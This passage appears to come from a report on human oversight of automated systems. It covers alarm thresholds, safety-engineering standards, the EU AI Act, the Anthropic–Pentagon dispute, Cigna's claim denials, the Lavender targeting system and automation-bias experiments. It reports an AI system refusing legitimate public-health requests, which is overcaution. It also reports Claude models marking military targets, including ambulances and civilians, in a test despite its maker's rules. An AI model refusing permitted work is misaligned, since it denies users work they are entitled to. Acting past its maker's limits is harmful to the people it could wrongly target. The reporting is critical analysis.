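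Twenty false alarms for each extra detection seems easy to accept for a chest scan, where a false alarm usually means a second look and a miss can mean a death. It is much harder to accept when a benefits agency suspends payments as soon as the system flags a case, because twenty families lose their income for each extra fraud caught. In a targeting system, a false alarm puts a civilian building on a target list, and a miss leaves out a weapons store that may later be used to kill people. Reasonable people will disagree about the right ratio, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to whoever configures the software.

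The harm of a false alarm also depends on what the overseer does with it. At the lower threshold she has 585 alarms to check, which takes about 98 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 28 hours at the higher threshold. Most of the 585 are false, so she may learn to dismiss them on sight, since that would usually be right. At the higher threshold she has more time, but 30 real cases raise no alarm. A radiologist who reads every scan anyway may still spot some of these cases, while an official who receives only flagged claims has no chance to.

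These figures also change from place to place. If only one patient in a thousand has the disease, the lower threshold produces 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. Neither the maker nor the hospital can choose a good threshold alone. The maker cannot know how common the disease is at each hospital that buys the system, and the hospital needs the system's sensitivity and specificity, which it can get only from the maker's measurements or its own test.

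### Who chooses it and who has to justify it

In hospitals, the choice of cut-off usually starts with the maker, who has to show a regulator how a medical device performs at the settings customers will use. The hospital may then have some discretion. Epic, which makes a widely used American hospital records system, recommended a range of cut-offs for its sepsis score. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the score at the cut-off their own hospital used. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and still raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. Changing the cut-off can't fix a score that separates patients so poorly, and the hospital could discover this only by testing the score on its own patients. The maker should therefore justify the range to the regulator, and the hospital should justify its choice within that range to patients and staff.

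A benefits agency may end up setting its threshold for investigation according to how many investigators it has. A manager with staff for 170 investigations picks the 170 highest-scoring cases, without anyone having decided how many wrongly accused families are acceptable. The agency still has to justify the result, whoever built the model, because the statute gives the agency the power to decide.

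Commanders work under rules of engagement that can specify how certain they must be about a target. Additional Protocol I also requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Neither rule sets the minimum score for putting a target on an AI system's list. An engineer or an intelligence analyst may therefore choose that score, and the commander who answers for the strike may know only that the building is on the list.

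A sensible division would have the maker report sensitivity and specificity across the whole range of thresholds. The organisation that uses the system would then choose a threshold based on its own figures for how common the condition is, and a senior person who can be held accountable for the choice would sign a statement of the reasons.

### Design first, vigilance last

Engineers who work on dangerous machines agree that safety should depend as little as possible on the person at the controls. They first try to remove the hazard by changing the design. If they can't, they add safeguards that work without anyone's attention, such as a physical guard or an automatic cut-out. Warnings, training and human vigilance come last, because people get tired and hurried and stop noticing alarms.

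The maker of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine ignored this order. An earlier model had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration, but the maker left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. The machine also showed cryptic error codes so often that operators got used to pressing a key and carrying on.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets the same order. The maker must consider safe design first, then protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and then safety information and, where appropriate, training. It must check that each measure works, evaluate the remaining risk, and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

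A companion standard, IEC 62366-1, covers use errors with devices. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected. The term does not imply that the user was careless. Makers must work out what errors people could make and test the finished design with representative users. Under the standard, they are not responsible for "abnormal use", meaning a deliberate violation that they could not reasonably prevent through the design.

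Under this standard, a radiologist who accepts a wrong "clear" mark because the software displays it in large green letters above the image has probably made a use error, while one who signs reports without opening the scans has probably gone beyond use error. The distinction matters for accountability because the maker has to foresee use errors. If the maker's own tests show that busy radiologists tend to follow the mark, it should change the display, perhaps by hiding the mark until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion, because an instruction in the manual to use independent judgement is the weakest measure available.

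The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, divides the order into five steps:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design.
2. Alter the design to reduce the risk.
3. Add engineered safety features or devices.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For hazards that could kill or severely injure someone, programmes should avoid relying on the fifth step alone. The standard also grades software by how much control it has, and software that acts on its own needs more rigorous design and testing than software that only informs an operator. A display that requires an operator to act immediately to prevent an accident also ranks above one that only informs. This grading describes the Patriot crews, who had ten seconds to veto, better than any label that only records a human in the loop.

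MIL-STD-882E divides responsibility between builder and user better than the medical standards do. It requires a named official to accept the remaining risk, with a higher rank required for a higher risk. A representative of the people who will use the system must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. ISO 14971 mainly addresses the maker. England's National Health Service fills this gap with two standards for health software, DCB0129 for the maker and DCB0160 for the organisation that installs it. Each party must keep its own safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. Cockburn's low assurance figure concerns these standards, so dividing the duties well has not ensured that hospitals and suppliers carry them out.

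The military standard has a different weakness because it was written for mishaps, which it defines largely as unintentional death, injury and damage. A missile that explodes on its launcher is clearly a mishap. The definition is harder to apply when a missile works perfectly but hits a building that software wrongly listed as a weapons store, because the strike was deliberate but the civilian deaths were unintentional. Armed forces generally treat such errors as a matter for targeting procedures and the law of war, so safety engineers may never examine the software's list.

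### The missing standard in public administration

Public administration has impact assessments, data protection rules and ethics guidance, but no generally accepted equivalent of these standards. Canada's directive on automated decision-making probably comes closest. It requires federal agencies to grade a system's impact on a four-level scale and meet stricter requirements at higher levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. But an agency can comply with most such instruments without showing that it tried to remove a hazard before it appointed a reviewer.

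For a fraud model like the Dutch one, the engineers' order would start with the consequences of the score. The agency could remove citizenship from the indicators and ensure that a score could never suspend payments. As a safeguard, the payment system could block the recovery of money until an official had entered evidence that did not come from the model. Training officials to treat the score with caution would come last. Agencies often start with training because it is cheap and requires no changes to the software.

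Setting the threshold in public administration involves a political choice, so safety engineering is a poor fit for that step. Everyone agrees that a radiation overdose is a harm, but ministers and claimants disagree about how strict a fraud policy should be. This disagreement is less of a problem for the rest of the method. If a family is entitled to a benefit under the statute and doesn't get it, that is an error by the agency's own standard, and the agency can look for ways to prevent it.

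The EU AI Act will introduce something close to the missing standard. Article 9 requires makers of high-risk systems to first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and then provide information and, where appropriate, training. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. So makers of fraud or eligibility models may for the first time have to take the same steps as makers of medical devices.

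### How the EU AI Act splits oversight

The Act calls the maker the provider and the using organisation the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

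- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, retain the logs it controls, and suspend use and tell the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Public bodies generally have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

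The split is reasonable, since only the maker can build an override into the software and only the agency can authorise an official to use it. But each side can comply and oversight can still fail. For example, the maker may supply an override button and a manual, and the agency may appoint a trained official, who still cannot tell which refusals are wrong. Nobody in this example has a clear duty to test the system and the official together on real cases. The maker's testing and the agency's monitoring could cover this, but only if they share their results.

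A deployer can also take over the maker's duties, because under Article 25 an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that picks a threshold from the range the maker tested should remain a deployer. Choosing a threshold well outside that range might count as a substantial modification if the change affects compliance and the maker had not planned for it in its original assessment. Makers therefore have a reason to document a useful range, and hospitals have a reason to stay within it.

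None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as law enforcement, migration and credit scoring. Annex III also covers the benefits systems. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, so companies cannot count on another delay if technical standards are late again.

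Late standards caused much of this delay. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to these late standards and to the slow creation of national frameworks. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mostly gained time. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. People who want stronger oversight have a different concern, which is that agencies and hospitals are buying systems now.

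Many of those systems may stay outside the Act for years. According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the recitals apply this test by type and model. The rule is stricter for systems intended for public authorities, which the original Act required to comply by August 2030 even if their design did not change. A hospital that wants Article 14's protections before then should write them into its purchase contract.

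For medical devices, the AI Act overlaps with EU device law, which already requires risk management and usability work. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes the compromise that negotiators reached in May. Machinery got a full exemption from the direct application of the Act, but medical devices got only a mechanism for limiting the Act's requirements where device law has similar ones. The European Commission has to work out the details. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) found mainly technical changes between that deal and the final text.

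The deal also narrowed the term "safety component", so that an AI function that only assists users does not automatically count as high-risk. The exception does not apply if a failure would endanger health or safety, so it is unlikely to help the maker of software that marks chest scans as clear.

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems that are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public or a private body does the work. The maker of a military targeting system therefore has no duty under Article 14 to give the commander a usable override. If a police force later uses an excluded system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The EU's lawmakers reasoned that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

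### American agencies and new weapons

The main AI policy for US civilian federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so agencies cannot avoid the memorandum just by adding a reviewer. They could still argue, however, that the output was not a principal basis for the reviewer's decision.

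For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before they deploy it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also take account of feedback from users and the public, and offer affected people a way to appeal. Where feasible, the system needs a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

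All these duties fall on the agency. M-25-21 affects makers only through the terms agencies demand in their contracts, so an agency that buys a model without asking for its error rates will struggle to do the testing the memorandum requires. The memorandum is also an instruction from the executive branch to its own agencies. It does not give a family that loses its benefits a right to sue, and a later administration can withdraw it. It does not cover national security systems.

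For weapons, the oldest relevant duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty belongs to the state even if it buys the weapon ready-made from a foreign company. The United States is not bound by the protocol, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policies, in addition to any senior review under Directive 3000.09.

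An Article 36 review could deal with the threshold properly, since a lawyer cannot judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them in the expected surroundings. But the protocol prescribes no method, and states do not have to publish their reviews. It is also unsettled how far the duty extends to software that only recommends targets. Such software is arguably part of a "means or method of warfare", and leaving it out makes little sense if it largely determines what the weapon hits. A retrained or replacement model also needs another review, because the earlier results may no longer hold.

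### May a maker put limits on a military system?

So far, the maker's duty has been to make the system safer for its purpose. A maker may also decide that its system is unsafe for some purposes and refuse to allow them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did this in its dealings with the Pentagon, and the dispute went to two courts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, after a deadline from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, President Trump ordered all federal agencies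 to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. A few days later, he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about who answers for military action. Commanders answer to their superiors and ultimately to an elected president for how a battle goes, while a company's executives do not. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operational decisions. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar point for the America First Policy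 Institute, a think tank. A company can criticise the government or decline its business, but if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on, the military cannot plan with confidence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so restricting Claude to lawful uses was too weak a limit. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

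Neither side fully rebuts the other. A lawful use can still be beyond what a model can do reliably, so "all lawful uses" is not a safety standard. But the Pentagon can judge reliability through its own testing and weapons reviews, and it can reasonably want the final say on the results. The surveillance limit is harder to defend on engineering grounds, because Anthropic was largely concerned about the state of the law, which legislators are supposed to settle.

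The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misapplied a statute that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The judge also examined the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. On the evidence, a deployed model does not change on its own, Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

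On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the other statute by two to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute did not require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but they based their decision on what it did to the product. Unlike the California court, they found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not in retaliation for the company's advocacy.

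The majority's view of the technical risk was broader too. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited earlier refusals of government requests, which Anthropic had since resolved. Such refusals can be a nuisance. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had legitimate reasons to send.

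Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. She warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review describes a similar danger for ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. These worries seem justified, since training a model always involves shaping what it will and won't do, and the majority's reading gives a maker no clear way to tell acceptable shaping from manipulation.

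On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

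The two courts disagreed about what the government may do to a maker that refuses its terms. Neither held that a maker is barred from limiting a military system, or that the Pentagon must buy one with limits. Other makers still negotiate limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon will accept some written restrictions, though much depends on who interprets them and what happens when the two sides disagree.

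A written restriction is also a weak control because it works only if the user obeys it. In the engineers' order, it belongs with the warnings and procedures at the bottom. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a test in which the evaluation firm Vals AI showed models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. Anthropic's rules bar using Claude to build targeting software, yet Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 per cent of its responses to plain requests. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes marked ambulances, medical staff and civilians. No automated filter blocked a response in any of the tests. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards. Vals AI did not test the military version, but the results support Anthropic's doubts about reliability and show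 that its rules did little to prevent this use.

Safety engineering would favour building the limit into the model, but the appeals court treated trained-in restrictions as a supply-chain risk. The two positions can be reconciled if the buyer knows about a limit and agrees to it before the system enters service. Military equipment has many built-in limits, such as fuses that keep a shell from arming too close to the gun, and commanders don't regard them as a manufacturer's veto. The maker could document what the model will refuse and how reliably, the armed force could test this under realistic conditions, and neither could change the limit without telling the other. A requirement to phone the company in the middle of an operation would meet none of these conditions. If the armed force wants the limit removed, the maker can decline to sell, or it can hand over its evidence of the danger and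 leave a named official to accept the risk in writing.

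## Giving the overseer time, information and authority

An official with training and an override button may still be unable to catch a wrong refusal. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what else she needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they call an overseer effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

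- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the harm.
- Self-control: she can choose any course open to her and carry it through, which requires her to be alert and free to act.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

The first three conditions are also roughly what makes a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An official who knowingly lets a wrong refusal stand out of laziness, when she could have corrected it, is ineffective and deserves blame. If she had no way of knowing it was wrong, she would be just as ineffective, but blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone.

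Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the conditions vague, because someone working beside a factory robot needs a different kind of power from someone checking university applications. This vagueness makes the conditions less useful after a mistake. If a radiologist misses a tumour, anyone can say she must have lacked sufficient access to the facts, since otherwise she would have seen it. The conditions work better as a checklist before the system is switched on, when the hospital can still change what the radiologist will see and how long she will have.

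| Condition | How it can fail | What the using organisation can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The case goes ahead whatever she enters | A right to refuse that takes effect at once |
| Epistemic access | She sees only a score, or has no time to look further | Enough minutes per case, and evidence that did not come from the system |
| Self-control | She is exhausted, or the work is too dull to hold her attention | Limits on shifts, breaks, varied work |
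| Fitting intentions | Her employer rewards speed or agreement | Protection from penalties for refusing |

An overseer's right to refuse is worth little if refusing changes nothing. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that have no effect, such as pressing a broken stop button or intervening in a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An official also has a pseudo-option if she can reject a fraud finding but the software returns it to her queue until she accepts it. Halting a whole production line is a real option, even if it is an unattractive one.

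The right evidence also has to reach the overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this into three questions: whether the relevant information is available in time, whether the overseer can notice it, and whether she interprets it correctly. A claimant's payslips may be on file, but an official who has to open another program to find them will often decide without them. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers interpreting a system's output but does not mention its input. That is a serious omission, because an official who can see that the model used last year's income can catch the error without understanding the model.

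An overseer's intentions depend on the job as well as the person. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also check the hiring software for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. A benefits official with a monthly target for closed cases has the same problem. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

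### The arithmetic of time

An agency effectively decides how long each case gets when it decides how many reviewers to appoint. One official with 1,000 cases in an eight-hour shift has 28.8 seconds for each, or 25.2 seconds if she takes an hour of breaks. If *N* cases each need *t* minutes and a reviewer has *T* working minutes in a shift, the agency needs *Nt*/*T* reviewers. Five minutes is enough to open a file and compare a payslip with the figure in the model. At that rate, 1,000 cases take 5,000 minutes, so the agency needs eleven reviewers, even if they take no breaks.

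Averages can mislead, though. If the official passes 950 cases in ten seconds each, she has almost six and a half minutes for each of the other 50. This is sensible if something other than the score helps her pick the right 50. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could pick them, for example by removing from review the job applicants whom a hiring system has obviously treated fairly. But whoever designs that filter decides which errors nobody will look for, so the agency has to test the filter as carefully as the model.

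### Review times at an insurer and in a war

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked each test or treatment against the conditions for which Cigna considered it acceptable. Cigna's doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches, and one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

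Many American states require insurers to have a company doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. An internal Cigna spreadsheet attributed 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022 to one doctor. Reviewing each claim for five minutes would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. According to former employees, the doctors did not see patients' records. Cigna also sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. They therefore lacked time and information, and the scorecards gave them a reason not to ask for either.

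One patient, himself a physician, appealed against Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although his own doctor had found the deficiency through that test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal.

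Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes for common, relatively cheap procedures after treatment, and denied that it was AI or an algorithm. On a separate fact page, Cigna wrote that it automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims it reviewed this way, that PxDx denials were less than 1 per cent of all its claims, and that most patients faced no extra cost from a denial.

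These replies matter for judging how much harm the process did, but they don't rebut the figure of 1.2 seconds, because a claim that software pays automatically never reaches a doctor. If the other 6 per cent produced 300,000 denials, Cigna put about five million claims through PxDx in two months, which is possible for a company with 18 million members. The argument about the word "algorithm" is also irrelevant to oversight, because a doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds has not reviewed them, whether they came from a neural network or a simple list.

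Patients have sued Cigna, and a federal judge in Sacramento allowed part of their case to proceed because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care, Courthouse News reported. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". When the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August, they were still exchanging evidence, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027.

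In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system used in the war in Gaza. It scored almost everyone there from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. From then on, officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One senior officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that it was a man, for example from the voice, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

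Twenty seconds is too short, but this check would have been weak even with more time. The officers listed typical mistakes: men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, police and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled a militant's, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most of these people would be male, so confirming that the target was a man would not reveal the mistake. An armed force could choose better evidence by listing the errors its system is known to make and working out what would reveal each one. For the phones, that might be recent confirmation of who was using them.

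If the 10 per cent error rate had held for all 37,000 people, the system would have marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. The real figure could have been higher, because officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets. They also described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets.

Some of the officers defended the practice. One did not think junior militants were worth the staff time in a war. The senior officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point about self-control is fair, since grief can distort judgement as badly as fatigue can. It is a reason to use a system with a known error rate, but it does not make a 20-second check a safeguard.

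The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The IDF told the *Guardian* that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, noted that his magazine, *Fortune*, could not verify what the unnamed officers had told +972. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tired analysts would explain such hurried reviews.

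Both accounts of the review could be partly true. An army can order its analysts to examine every target independently and then demand so many targets that they cannot do it. Records of how long the analysts spent and which files they opened could settle the matter, but outsiders don't have them.

### Do people catch the errors?

More time does not guarantee that people will use it to disagree. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to work through six written cases, more than twelve minutes for each. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating its output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after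 statistical adjustment. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations. The trial was small and used no real patients, but the doctors had better conditions than most overseers get.

Experience gives only partial protection against being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

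Explanations may do little to help overseers notice a model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time on their own, and a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The images should have exposed the bias, but they made no significant difference to accuracy.

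A common proposal is to have the overseer record an opinion before seeing the output. Sterz and colleagues explain that a score acts as an anchor, and people then notice the facts that fit it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters who goes first, the AI or the physician, with 70 American physicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 85 per cent, those who gave their own diagnosis first 82 per cent, and those who used only conventional resources 75 per cent. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. This is only weak evidence against recording an opinion first, because the practice is meant to protect against bad advice and the AI was usually right. A proper test would need many cases in which the AI is wrong.

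Officials may have a different weakness, called selective adherence, in which they follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, 904 people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. An official who accepts fraud warnings about immigrant families but questions those about everyone else would seem independent overall while adding her own bias.

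The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither over-reliance on the algorithm nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination. The civil servants might also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. If the scandal was the reason, their alertness may fade as people forget it.

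Officials have also caught errors in real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline see a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations needed a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, staff had the caller's account and county records, which gave them independent evidence of the kind that Cigna's doctors reportedly lacked.

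Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task, identifying aircraft. Participants could change their answers after a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected how people responded.

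The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results may not apply to trained officers. If they do, a short introductory course could make officers more inclined to over-rely on AI. Practice on the system's actual mistakes seems more promising than general lessons. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who met system errors during training became better at spotting them later. But they describe the evidence as inconsistent, both on training and on showing people how confident the system is. Before an organisation relies on its overseers, it therefore has to test them on cases with known errors.

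### When the software leaves one choice

If people choose badly, a designer can remove the bad options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, examined how this affects an overseer's sense of responsibility, analysing data from 274 of the 280 people they recruited online. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, had already published other results from the same experiment.

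Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone, with readings such as battery level, altitude and wind speed. Ten seconds before the end, a sound signalled a problem, such as strong wind or a failed camera. The participant then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and it was always selectable. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

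The single-option group was more accurate than each of the other groups and decided faster. The accuracy gain was built into the design, since the only available action was always the right one. Cutting six options to four or two brought no significant gain in the main comparison. In a more detailed model in the 2024 paper, the six-option group started about 15 percentage points behind the two-option group, but the gap had almost disappeared by the ninth decision.

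After the last crash, participants rated how responsible they were for it. Those with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the groups that had a choice did not differ significantly from one another. People with one option also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they had known less about it. They did not blame the AI's developer more than the other groups did.

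In the tenth video, however, the drone would have crashed whatever people did. Those with several options still felt more responsible for the crash, presumably because they thought another option might have worked. An organisation could exploit this by giving overseers useless options so that they accept the blame, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove ineffective options as long as a meaningful choice remains. That seems reasonable, but it would have achieved little in their experiment, because performance clearly improved only when no choice was left. They recognise this problem and ask whether the law should require human oversight where the person adds nothing to safety. It is hard to see why the law should require it for a task like this one, with a perfect system.

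According to the 2024 paper, the single-option group also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both differences grew over the ten videos. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were also more accurate, though success may have made them feel more autonomous. The paper cites a case study of loan officers who could only enter data and pass on the software's decision. Some began to manipulate the data to regain control over the results. If an employer doesn't let workers reject the software's decisions, some may therefore override them secretly.

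Faas and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their simulation. The participants were not experienced drone operators, and nobody was hurt when they failed. Most finished in about 40 minutes, which is a poor guide to how people would perform over months of shifts. The AI also always offered the right action when there was one. With a fallible system, the single-option group could have been no more accurate than the software.

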